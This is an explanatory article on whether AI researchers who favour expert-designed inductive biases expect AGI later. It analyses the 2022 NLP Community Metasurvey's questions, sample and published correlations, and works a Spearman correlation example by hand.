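# Do researchers who think AI needs built-in structure expect AGI later? The survey evidence

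## The two questions, and why their answers might go together

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how much people must design into a machine before it can learn well. Some think experts have to supply structure, such as rules of grammar or operations on symbols. Others think general learning methods are enough, given sufficient data and computation. Researchers also disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI at roughly the human level, and especially about when it will arrive. People often assume that researchers who think AI needs designed structure also expect AGI later. A survey can test this assumption if it collects both opinions in a usable form.

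### Inductive bias: a parser and a language model

In the sentence "the dog near the trees barks", the verb agrees with "dog", although "trees" stands right before it. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A linguist who writes one by hand gives it the rules that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, that a noun phrase may contain a smaller phrase such as "near the trees", and that the verb agrees with the main noun of its subject. Such a parser handles the example correctly without having processed any text before. It also can't mistakenly match the verb to the nearest noun, because the linguist gave it no rule for doing so.

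A language model starts without any of this. It is a neural network that learns by predicting words in a large body of text and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. Suppose the text contained only short sentences such as "the dog barks" and "the trees fall". Matching the verb to the subject's main noun would then fit every example, and so would matching it to the nearest noun. The network's inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn one of these rules rather than the other.

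*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines an inductive bias that way, as something that lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the data it observes. The paper credits the idea to Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 wording Gordon and desJardins quote as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The hand-written parser is an extreme case of an inductive bias that experts build in deliberately. According to Battaglia and colleagues, a strong bias usually makes a system less flexible but lets it learn from fewer examples, and a bias that fits the problem badly makes the results worse.

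A language model has inductive biases too, though nobody wrote them down as rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments in which networks learned to turn statements into questions. In the earlier one, the networks learned a shortcut based on word order. Other researchers later kept the training data but changed the training objective, and their models learned the rule based on grammatical structure.

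A network can also acquire a bias from one body of data and carry it over to the next task. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested this by giving models already trained on raw text new examples that supported a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well, then checking which rule each model adopted. It concludes that training on raw text can teach models to prefer the grammatical rule, but that the models of the time needed abundant data to learn this preference. So everyone in the debate can agree that AI needs some bias and still disagree about whether that bias must be "expert-designed".

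Language technology has moved away from built-in structure such as parsers. In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Manning (2022) attributes the breakthroughs of the preceding decade to simple neural network computations repeated at very large scale over huge amounts of data. The older systems he describes were built by hand, and the later ones kept declarative knowledge of language separate from the procedures that used it.

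### Nativism and empiricism

The dispute has an older form in philosophy and psychology. Nativism is the view that minds need rich inborn structure, and empiricism is the view that minds develop mostly through general learning from experience. Nativists in linguistics make the "poverty of the stimulus" argument that what children hear is consistent with many grammars, so something innate must narrow the possibilities. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) summarises their opponents' reply that general learning mechanisms can recover the grammar from regularities in the input.

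The best-known case for general methods in AI is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that the same pattern has recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a method that relies on more computation overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that developers should "build in only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", chiefly search and learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, where he remarked that the argument suited the way many newer entrants to AI already thought.

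Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had argued the opposite a year earlier. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) describes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. Marcus proposed ten things that AI might need from the start, among them representations of objects, operations over variables, and causality. In a 2017 debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus concluded, "It's time for AI to take nativism more seriously."

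Marcus's main example was AlphaGo and its successors, game-playing programs from the company DeepMind, which had described one of them as starting from a blank slate. Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's programmers had built in the rules of the game, the layout of the board and a procedure for searching through possible moves. He inferred that this structure explained part of the programs' success, since an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games had much less of it. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and DeepMind had published no test of that.

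Sutton also uses Go, but he treats the search procedure as the leading example of a general method that wins by using a lot of computation. So the two men classify much the same machinery in opposite ways. Their disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what counts as built-in structure. In a survey, two researchers with identical views of how a Go program works could therefore give opposite answers when asked whether AI needs expert-designed structure.

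Evidence from language models has weakened the strongest nativist claims but has not refuted the moderate ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cites a competition in which models trained on a small corpus, including speech addressed to children, did better on a standard test of syntax than models trained on trillions of words. But because networks have biases of their own, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls the claim that they refute Chomsky somewhat premature and expects moderate nativists and moderate empiricists to converge on a middle position.

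### From needed structure to a later date

The argument that connects the two questions has three steps:

1. AGI needs structure that experts design.
2. Nobody yet knows how to design it.
3. So AGI is further off than it would be if existing methods and more computation were enough.

Marcus's paper bears on the first two. He suspected that many different tasks have their own innate requirements, though he called it "an open empirical question" whether AGI needs innate machinery like that of humans. On the design problem, he thought his list of ten was incomplete, having noticed afterwards that he had left out time, and he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across a broad range of problems. Neither his paper nor Sutton's essay gives a date for AGI, so any date drawn from them is the reader's inference.

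But the fact that "nobody yet knows" doesn't show that the search will be long. Marcus explained the ignorance by saying "we haven't really tried". A problem that few people have worked on may turn out to be hard, or it may be solved quickly once more people try.

A person can therefore accept that AGI needs designed structure and still expect AGI soon, if they reject the claim that nobody knows how to design that structure. They might think that the design already exists in outline. Marcus described DeepMind's Go programs as hybrids of deep learning and traditional symbolic techniques, close to what he had been advocating, and someone who took them as the template could think that most of the remaining work is engineering. They might also think that experts need to supply very little of the structure. Battaglia and colleagues, who think that structured representations are key to human-like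 abilities, propose networks whose architecture makes them represent entities and the relations between them. The networks learn what the entities and relations are during training, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

This position is easy to confuse with the view that a network can learn all the structure it needs from raw data. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) offers some evidence for that view for grammar, using a model with little built-in bias, though it presents this only as a possibility. Someone persuaded by such results would reject the first step, because no expert designs the structure, but might still tick "agree" on a questionnaire that asked only whether AI needs structure.

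Denying that AGI needs designed structure doesn't imply an early date either. A follower of Sutton might think that the decisive learning methods are still undiscovered, or that the necessary computation is decades away. So the argument predicts at most a tendency for the two answers to go together. The strength of that tendency among researchers is an empirical question, and in 2018 Marcus called their views on innateness "largely unknown", partly because so few of them discussed the question.

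### What a survey must contain to test the link

To test whether the two views go together, a survey must ask the same respondents whether AI needs designed structure and when they expect AGI. Answers from two separate surveys may differ only because the surveys reached different groups of people.

The question about AGI must also ask for a timeline, either a year (such as the year by which the respondent gives AGI a 50% chance) or a probability by a fixed year. Vaguer questions are not enough, because a researcher may think that recent work is a real advance towards AGI and that AGI is still sixty years away. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, a poll of researchers in natural language processing that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, covered both structure and AGI but did not ask for a date.

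Finally, the analyst needs individual-level data, with each person's answers to both questions, because the totals alone are not enough to tell whether the answers are linked. Suppose that 50 of 100 respondents say AGI needs designed structure and 50 expect AGI after 2050. These could be the same 50 people, which would be a perfect link in the expected direction, or two groups with no one in common, which would be a perfect link in the opposite direction.

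### Spearman correlation, worked by hand

When the same people answer both questions, a common measure of the link between their answers is the Spearman correlation, written ρ. It compares people's rank order on one question with their rank order on the other, and runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that the two orders are identical, −1 means that they are exactly reversed, and 0 means that there is no tendency either way.

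Here are six invented respondents. Each gives a confidence from 0 to 100 that AGI needs expert-designed structure, and a year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The lowest answer in each column gets rank 1, and d is the difference between a person's two ranks.

| Respondent | Structure needed (0–100) | Year for AGI | Rank, structure | Rank, year | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
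| A | 95 | 2036 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 80 | 2090 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 65 | 2060 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 2045 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 2031 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 10 | 2034 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14. For n people without tied answers the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

which gives 1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. The sign is positive, as the argument from needed structure predicts. Had the survey asked for the probability of AGI by 2040 instead of a year, the same opinions would have produced a negative number, so the sign means nothing until one knows which way the questions run.

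Respondent A thinks AGI needs designed structure and believes the design is almost ready. Without A, the correlation among the other five is 0.9. Only the order of the answers matters, so B could have answered 2300 without changing the result. Six people are far too few to prove anything, since randomly shuffling the six years among them gives a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in eight. In real surveys, a scale with four possible answers produces many ties. Tied respondents each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and the analyst computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation on those ranks, because the short formula is exact only without ties.

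Squaring the correlation shows how much one answer helps in predicting the other. With no information about the six respondents, the best guess for the rank of each person's year is the middle rank, 3.5, and the squared errors add up to 17.5. With the structure ranks, the best guesses come from the best-fitting straight line through the six pairs, and the squared errors add up to 11.2. That is 36% less, and 0.6 squared is 0.36. Statisticians say that one ranking "explains" 36% of the variance in the other, but this does not imply that one causes the other. The typical error, which is the square root of the average squared error, shrinks by only a fifth. At a correlation of 0.3, the explained share is 9% and the typical error shrinks by less than 5%.

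## The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey: who answered and what they were asked

In the NLP Community Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues asked a few hundred researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to respond to statements about built-in structure and about AGI. Each researcher's answers on the two subjects can therefore be compared. But the survey did not ask when they expected AGI, so it can test whether researchers who favor built-in structure expect AGI later only if the wording of one of the AGI statements allows it to stand in for a timeline.

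The team modelled the survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which philosophers report their own positions and guess how common each position is in their profession. It looked for issues that NLP researchers often discuss and publicly disagree about. It voted to cut a long list to about thirty, and in February and March 2022 it tested the wording on about 26 people, mostly from computer science and linguistics departments in the United States. The survey ran from May to June. In *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, Michael (2022) asked researchers for about 20 minutes and promised a $10 donation to a non-profit for each of the first 1,000 participants.

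### Who answered

The survey drew 480 complete responses. Michael and colleagues report results only for the 327 respondents in their target group, people who said they had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the core venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. According to the ACL's archive of papers, 6,323 people met that condition, so about 5% of the target group answered.

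The team advertised the survey on Twitter, by email to ACL members, on Slack channels and WeChat, and with flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. It also wrote personally to 568 authors who had at least eight qualifying papers. When asked how they had last heard of the survey, 37% of the 327 named Twitter, 21% the ACL email, 19% another mailing list or messaging channel, 15% word of mouth and 3% the advertising at the conference.

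These channels reached some parts of the field much better than others. Michael and colleagues compare their respondents with the ACL's membership in the summer of 2021:

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of ACL members |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 35% |
| Asia and Pacific | 8% | 26% |
| China | 3% | 9% |
| India | 1% | 5% |
| Japan | 0.8% | 5% |
| Students | 35% | 53% |

ACL members only roughly represent the target group, since many members, especially students, have not published two recent papers. But the gap for Asia is too large for this mismatch to explain. The team noticed the gap during the survey and made extra efforts to reach researchers in China, with little success.

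Academics made up 73% of respondents and people in industry 22%. Faculty and senior managers made up 41%. On Twitter, 18% routinely posted about NLP and another 58% followed the discussion without posting much. Nobody knows the true share of academics or Twitter users in the target group, but Michael and colleagues think both are probably over-represented. The high share of academics matters here because people associate scaling with industry, where the largest models come from.

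The team decided not to reweight the answers to correct for these imbalances. It had no reliable figures for the target group, and its very few respondents from Asia may not have been typical of researchers there, so giving their answers extra weight would mostly have amplified noise. The percentages therefore describe the 327 people who chose to answer and are less reliable as estimates for the whole field.

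### How respondents answered

Respondents answered each statement with "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The team left out a neutral option because it wanted people to consider which side they were on. The instructions told respondents to pick a weak answer even for a position like "depends, leaning negative". Those who could not take a side could answer "insufficiently informed on the issue", "question is ill-posed" or "prefer not to say". On every statement, fewer than 20% chose one of these three answers, and on three quarters of the statements fewer than 10% did.

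The published percentages leave those answers out and add "agree" and "weakly agree" together. A figure of 51% therefore means that 51% of the people who took a side at least leaned towards the statement. Weak agreement can make up most of such a total. For example, 30% agreed or weakly agreed that NLP funding and jobs would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree". Even a random sample of 327 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a figure near 50%.

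The questionnaire had 32 such statements, and respondents also guessed how many colleagues would agree with each. If they finished in the advertised 20 minutes, they spent less than 19 seconds on each answer, even without counting the questions about their background. Michael and colleagues suspect that some people replaced a hard question with an easier one, perhaps considering whether AI will make things strange fairly soon when asked whether it will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also suggest reading the answers as a mixture of belief and signalling, since a respondent may agree with a statement mainly to side with a camp they associate with it.

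### The eight statements on structure and AGI

Two groups of four statements are relevant to the link between views on built-in structure and expectations about AGI. In Michael and colleagues' numbering, the first digit is the section of the questionnaire. Section 2 covered scale and inductive bias, and section 3 covered AGI and major risks. The last column gives respondents' average guess of how many colleagues would agree.

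| Item | Statement | Agreed | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2-1 | "Scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques will be sufficient" to solve in practice "any important real-world problem or application in NLP", given the computation and data "that could come to exist this century" | 17% | 47% |
| Q2-2 | "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory" (word senses or syntax, for example) "will be necessary" for solving in practice "some important real-world problems or applications in NLP" | 50% | 38% |
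| Q2-3 | "Expert-designed strong inductive biases" (in the style of universal grammar, symbolic systems or "cognitively-inspired computational primitives") "will be necessary" for solving in practice "some important real-world problems or applications in NLP" | 51% | 37% |
| Q2-4 | One or more of "the five most-cited systems in 2030" will probably draw clear inspiration from "specific, non-trivial results" of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
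| Q3-1 | "Understanding the potential development" of AGI, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% | 56% |
| Q3-2 | "Recent developments in large-scale ML modeling", such as language models, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |
| Q3-3 | Automation of labour through advances in AI "could plausibly lead to" economic and social change this century "on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution" | 73% | 57% |
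| Q3-4 | It is plausible that decisions by AI or machine learning (ML) systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | 36% | 37% |

Universal grammar, in Q2-3, is the linguist Noam Chomsky's term for an inborn grammatical endowment that all humans share.

Q2-3 comes closest to the claim that AI needs expert-designed structure, and respondents split almost evenly on it. But it says only that expert-designed biases are necessary for "some" important problems in NLP, so a single such problem would make it true. A researcher could think that large language models will handle almost everything, but that translation for a language with only a few thousand written sentences will always need hand-written rules. That researcher should agree with Q2-3, and also with Q2-2 if the rules use linguistic categories, but neither answer would commit them to any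 view of what AGI needs.

The half of respondents who agreed were saying that some important problems in NLP need expert-designed structure, not that language technology in general does. The word "some" is easily dropped in retelling, and Michael and colleagues drop it themselves when they describe these answers as being about what it will take to solve "any important problem in NLP".

Q2-1 is a strong claim in the opposite direction, that existing techniques, scaled up, will be enough to solve every important problem. A researcher who expects even one of these problems to need a new idea should disagree. So the 83% who rejected Q2-1 include people who think scaling will solve most of the important problems.

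Rejecting Q2-1 also didn't commit anyone to Q2-3. Since 17% agreed with the first and 51% with the second, at least 32% of respondents agreed with neither, even if no one agreed with both. Some of these people will have given one of the "other" answers. The rest presumably think that progress needs something new, such as a better learning algorithm, that experts don't have to build in as strong biases. Dividing respondents into one camp for structure and one for scaling leaves out this substantial group.

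Someone who thinks a system needs explicit linguistic structure but can learn it from data would also give different answers to Q2-2 and Q2-3. Q2-4 is a prediction about citations and the sources of ideas, and a system could take inspiration from cognitive science without containing any linguistic structure. Michael and colleagues found the 61% agreement with Q2-4 particularly surprising because, in their view, the most-cited systems of 2022 did not meet the condition. Those systems did borrow rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, but these notions are much older than 50 years.

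### Nothing about when

None of the 32 statements is about when AGI will arrive. A member of the team wrote in *Survey of NLP Researchers*, an online forum post presenting the results, that the survey "didn't target AGI timelines".

Q3-1 is about priorities. A researcher may want the field to prepare for AGI because they expect it in ten years, or because they expect it in sixty and think preparation will take that long. Another may expect AGI soon but think its risks are someone else's responsibility. The forum post lists the 58% for Q3-1 under the heading "NLP is on a path to AGI", which describes Q3-2 better.

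Q3-2 is the closest of the four to a question about timelines, but it concerns the direction of progress and doesn't address how much distance remains or whether further steps of the same kind will be enough. A researcher who believes that AGI needs both large language models and expert-designed symbolic machinery could consistently agree with both Q3-2 and Q2-3.

Q3-3 and Q3-4 do mention a period, "this century", which at the time of the survey meant the next 78 years. Someone who expected an economic upheaval in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2095 would both agree with Q3-3. Respondents could also agree if they thought the upheaval was only plausible, and Michael and colleagues concede that readers could take "plausible" to mean either possible or likely. In the comments on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one reader said that for some people the word might mean at least a 1% chance, and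 for others only that something is not completely impossible. The team member replied that much of the wording came from the pilot tests, in which participants had pushed for statements that people would see as controversial.

Q3-3 and Q3-4 do not mention AGI either. Automation could transform the economy through many narrow systems, and 23% of respondents agreed with Q3-3 while rejecting the claim that AGI should be a priority. On Q3-4, some respondents dismissed the idea that anyone would hand an AI the "big red button". Others thought that a mistake by a system in a minor role, such as providing one indicator among several, could be catastrophic if international tensions were high enough. Someone with the second scenario in mind can agree with Q3-4 and still think AGI is impossible.

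In their charts, Michael and colleagues label Q3-3 "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change". The word "soon" is not in the statement itself, and respondents saw only the full statements, not the chart labels. A reader who looks only at the chart could easily mistake the 73% for a forecast about the near future.

Even a question about dates would have been hard to interpret, because the survey left AGI undefined. Michael and colleagues did this deliberately, expecting that some respondents would object to any definition. They told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should use it. They also left "understand" undefined in the section on language models, where many respondents complained that they would have preferred a fixed definition. Two people who agreed with Q3-2 may therefore have had quite different kinds of AGI in mind, such as a program that can converse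 well on any subject and one that can do every human job.

Readers can infer little about when a respondent expects AGI from the answers to Q3-1 through Q3-4. A respondent who gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2035 and one who gives it an even chance by 2090 could answer all four questions identically. Both could think that language models are a significant step toward AGI, that the field should study the risks, that automation could transform the economy before 2100, and that a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war is not plausible.

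### What respondents expected of their colleagues

Respondents made their guesses by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. A range of 0–20% counts as 10%, so no average can fall below 10% or rise above 90%, and people who are unsure will tend to choose the middle range. These two effects may explain some of the gap between guesses and answers.

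It can hardly account for all of the gap on Q2-1, the largest in the survey. Respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues believed scaling would suffice, but only 17% did. They also underestimated support for all three statements in favour of linguistics and built-in structure, by 12 to 19 points. (For Q2-3, the text of the 2023 paper gives the average guess as 31% but its charts give 37%, and only 37% fits that range.) Their guesses about AGI were within two points on Q3-1, Q3-2 and Q3-4, but 16 points too low on Q3-3. Michael and colleagues report that respondents who felt completely confident in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group.

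The guesses show that in 2022 many supporters of built-in structure probably thought they were in a smaller minority than they were. One known method for pooling opinions picks the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted, and it does better than a majority vote on factual questions where only a well-informed minority knows the truth. It would favour Q2-2 and Q2-3, whose support respondents underestimated, but Michael and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion because the method's record on forecasts is more mixed.

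### Since June 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about five months after the survey closed. The large models respondents would have known included GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. In the 2023 version of their paper, Michael and colleagues ask how views may have changed since the survey, but they offer no new data on opinions. They cite mixed evidence. Some researchers had argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a step towards AGI, and scaling up the training data had brought further gains. But the best models also relied on new techniques, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback it generates from written principles.

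Julian Michael, the survey's first author, has since written about the underlying dispute in *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory* (Michael, 2023), which recalls an earlier suggestion that computational linguistics swings every twenty years between rationalism, which starts from theory, and empiricism, which starts from data. A return to rationalism was due in the 2010s, but Michael writes that it didn't happen and that NLP is "more Empiricist than ever". Yet about half of the survey's respondents seemed to expect a reversal, though Q2-2 and Q2-3 set no deadline for one. Michael still thinks that formal theories of language will probably be pivotal in designing trustworthy systems, and proposes that people collect data with as few theoretical assumptions as possible and use machine learning to construct the theory from them. Someone with this view might agree that linguistic structure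 is necessary (Q2-2) but object to "expert-designed" (Q2-3).

In the call for participation, Michael hoped that the results would serve as a reference point for "future surveys". More than four years after the fieldwork, nobody appears to have repeated the metasurvey. Thomson and colleagues (2025) showed that a repeat is feasible in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, for which they ran two identical surveys of 149 NLP and machine learning researchers, one in 2022 and one in 2024. They asked whether researchers can reproduce each other's results, not about structure or AGI. Repeating the metasurvey word for word would also raise a difficulty, since "recent developments" in Q3-2 and "established existing techniques" in Q2-1 now refer to different systems from those of 2022.

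*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey most similar to the metasurvey, carried out between November 2024 and January 2025. It followed the metasurvey's recruitment method and also asked respondents how widely colleagues shared their view. The 303 complete responses came from NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent, though more said so of future systems built on similar technology. From a list of criteria for intelligence, 83% chose reasoning as relevant, and 59% thought that current systems lacked it.

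The difference between that 29% and the 57% for Q3-2 doesn't show that researchers lost enthusiasm for AI after ChatGPT, because a system can be a significant step towards AGI without being intelligent itself, and the two surveys reached different mixtures of fields. Højer and colleagues asked neither whether AI needs expert-designed structure nor when AGI will arrive. They published their response data, but Michael and colleagues had promised to keep individual answers to the metasurvey private. Outsiders who want to know how its answers on structure and AGI are related have to rely on the correlations that Michael's team calculated.

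## How strongly the metasurvey's answers go together

Michael and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation for every pair of the survey's 32 statements, but printed only the strongest ones as numbers. No pair joining a statement about structure to one about AGI was among them, so the link between the two subjects is weak at most. Its correlation can't be larger than about 0.28 in either direction, and it may be close to zero. The team doesn't state this limit, but it follows from the correlations they printed and how they calculated them.

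### How the team turned answers into correlations

Michael and colleagues ranked the answers in the order "disagree", "weakly disagree", "other", "weakly agree", "agree". "Other" covers the three ways of not taking a side, so someone who called a statement about AGI ill-posed is placed halfway between its supporters and its opponents. That is debatable, since a person who rejects a question is not neutral about it. They acknowledge the problem and report that leaving out the "other" answers gives nearly identical results.

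With only five possible answers, most of the 327 respondents are tied, so the distance in rank between two answers depends on how many people chose them. Suppose 10 of 100 people disagree, 20 weakly disagree, 10 give another answer, 35 weakly agree and 25 agree. The 10 who disagree each get rank 5.5, and the 25 who agree each get rank 88.

Michael and colleagues treat a correlation as statistically significant if it is larger than 0.11 in either direction. This threshold depends on the sample size. If two opinions were unrelated in the whole field, about 95% of random samples of 327 people would give a correlation between −0.11 and +0.11. A significant correlation can still be tiny, because a correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the variance in ranks. The 32 statements also make 496 pairs, so about 25 pairs would pass the threshold by chance even if none of the opinions were related.

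### The printed correlations

The 2022 version of the paper prints the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different sections of the questionnaire, and the 2023 version prints the top 10. Eight of the 20 involve a statement about structure or AGI:

| Statement on structure or AGI | Statement from another section | Correlation | Rank variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent developments are significant steps toward AGI (Q3-2) | A model trained only on text could understand language (Q4-1) | +0.42 | 18% |
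| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | A model trained only on text could understand language (Q4-1) | −0.38 | 14% |
| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | NLP should draw more on other sciences (Q5-7) | +0.35 | 12% |
| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | The field focuses too much on scale (Q5-1) | +0.34 | 12% |
| Scaling existing techniques will be sufficient (Q2-1) | A model trained only on text could understand language (Q4-1) | +0.30 | 9% |
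| Linguistic structure is necessary (Q2-2) | A model trained on images and other data as well could understand language (Q4-2) | −0.30 | 9% |
| Scaling existing techniques will be sufficient (Q2-1) | A model trained on images and other data as well could understand language (Q4-2) | +0.29 | 8% |
| Recent developments are significant steps toward AGI (Q3-2) | Text-only tests can measure understanding (Q4-3) | +0.28 | 8% |

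Q4-1, the statement that appears most often in the second column, is that "some generative model trained only on text" could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computation. This is a claim about what is possible in principle, so a researcher who thought that no model of 2022 understood anything could still agree with it. 51% of respondents agreed. Those who agreed were more likely to see recent work as a step toward AGI and to think that scaling would be sufficient, and less likely to think that NLP needs linguistic structure.

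The statement closest to the claim that AI needs designed structure, about expert-designed inductive biases (Q2-3), does not appear in any of the 20 printed correlations. Neither does the prediction that linguistics or cognitive science will inspire the most-cited systems (Q2-4). So the printed evidence that people who believe in built-in structure doubt language models covers only linguistic structure, such as syntax and word senses. For expert-designed biases in general, the paper shows only that no correlation with a statement from another section was stronger than 0.28.

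Respondents' backgrounds explain little of these patterns. The strongest correlation between a personal characteristic and any answer was −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that private firms have too much influence. Women were more likely than men to think linguistic structure necessary (65% against 42%) and less likely to think that a text-only model could understand language (37% against 58%). These gender differences contribute to the correlation between the two answers, but a rough calculation from the percentages attributes only about 0.04 of the 0.38 to them. Respondents in the United States were also more likely than those in Europe to think that a text-only model could understand language (61% against 31%).

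One of the other 12 entries looks like a mistake. Both versions of the paper give a correlation of +0.38 between the view that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value (Q1-5) and the view that a model trained on images and other data could understand language (Q4-2). It's hard to see why these should go together. The list has no entry pairing Q4-2 with progress toward AGI (Q3-2), although Q3-2 correlates at +0.42 with the text-only version of Q4-2. Most likely, the entry should name Q3-2 instead of Q1-5. If so, the error doesn't affect the limit of 0.28, because the correct pair could be a structure–AGI pair only if both of the entry's labels were wrong.

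### The missing pairs

The four statements about structure and four about AGI make 16 pairs, none of which is among the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different sections. The weakest correlations on that list are 0.28, so each of the 16 must lie between about −0.28 and +0.28. At either end of that range, one answer would explain about 8% of the variance in the ranks of the other.

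A pair's absence from the list doesn't show that its correlation is zero, or even unusually small. The list includes only 20 of the 417 pairs of statements from different sections. If those 20 had been chosen at random, there would have been a nearly 50% chance that none of the 16 pairs appeared. A correlation of −0.20 between structure and AGI would be highly significant by the team's standard but still wouldn't make the list.

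The limit also applies only to the people who answered. Even in a random sample of 327, a correlation of −0.28 would be compatible with anything from roughly −0.17 to −0.38 among all NLP researchers. The respondents were a self-selected 5% of the target group, so the uncertainty about the whole field is greater.

Both versions of the paper contain a grid of all the correlations, but it shows them as shades of colour without numbers, and readers can't reliably tell −0.05 from −0.15 by shade. Michael and colleagues also refer readers to an online dashboard for exploring the results, including how answers relate to respondents' backgrounds, but they don't say whether it gives the correlation between two opinions. They calculated all 16 numbers, so they could settle the question by publishing them.

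### What a correlation of −0.28 would mean

Percentages make the limit easier to judge. If every respondent simply agreed or disagreed, the correlation between two statements would fix how far apart their supporters and opponents are. Let *a* be the share of people who agree with the first statement and *b* the share who agree with the second. The difference in support for the second statement, between people who agree with the first and people who don't, is

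difference = ρ × √(b(1 − b)) / √(a(1 − a)).

For linguistic structure (Q2-2), *a* is 50%, and for progress toward AGI (Q3-2), *b* is 57%. With ρ = −0.28 the difference is −0.28 × 0.495 / 0.5, or about −28 percentage points. Since the two halves must average 57%, about 43% of those who think linguistic structure necessary would see progress toward AGI, against about 71% of the rest. Smaller correlations give smaller differences:

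| Correlation between Q2-2 and Q3-2 | See progress toward AGI, among those who think structure necessary | See progress toward AGI, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 57% |
| −0.11 | 52% | 62% |
| −0.20 | 47% | 67% |
| −0.28 | 43% | 71% |

These numbers are calculated from the published totals, not counted from real respondents. Collapsing four or five answers into two usually weakens a correlation, so at −0.28 the true difference would more likely be below 28 points than above it. At +0.28 the last row would be reversed, and supporters of structure would be more likely to see progress toward AGI. The published figures don't rule this out.

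A 28-point difference would be noticeable across a large group of researchers, but it would not help much in guessing what any one of them thinks. Someone who always guessed "sees progress" would be right 57% of the time, the overall share who hold that view. Knowing each person's view on linguistic structure would raise this to 64%.

Expert-designed biases (Q2-3) give almost the same numbers, because 51% agreed with that statement. Only 17% agreed that scaling will be sufficient (Q2-1), so a correlation of +0.28 would mean that about 88% of them saw progress toward AGI, compared with 51% of everyone else. The difference is larger because a small group has to differ more from everyone else to produce the same correlation.

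For comparison, Michael and colleagues report the actual percentages for two pairs of statements. The first pair is about AGI. Among people who thought AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers, 74% also saw progress toward it, compared with 37% of those who didn't think so. The team calls these views "highly correlated", and their correlation is about 0.37 when the answers are treated as yes or no. The largest possible correlation between views on structure and views on AGI is about three quarters of that.

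The two questions in the other pair come from different sections, and the pair did not make the list of 20. Of those who expected NLP to have a good effect on the world, 32% thought a catastrophe caused by AI was plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. This gap is also 28 points, but the yes-or-no correlation is only about −0.20 because just 13% of respondents were pessimistic about NLP's effect. A pair can therefore be missing from the list even when the groups disagree noticeably.

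Even with a correlation of −0.28, more than a fifth of all respondents (43% of 50%) would hold both that NLP needs linguistic structure and that recent developments are significant steps toward AGI. With a weaker negative correlation the share would be larger, reaching about 28% if there were no correlation.

The totals alone also imply that most people who saw large models as progress toward AGI thought something more than scaling would be needed for at least some important NLP problems. While 57% saw progress toward AGI, only 17% thought that scaling existing techniques would solve every important NLP problem. At least 40% or so must therefore have seen the progress without accepting the claim about scaling, which is about 70% of those who saw progress.

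### Why views on understanding don't fill the gap

Two of the printed correlations are too weak to establish the missing one, between views on linguistic structure and views on progress toward AGI. People who thought that a text-only model could understand language tended to reject linguistic structure (−0.38) and to see progress toward AGI (+0.42). It doesn't follow that people who reject linguistic structure tend to see progress toward AGI.

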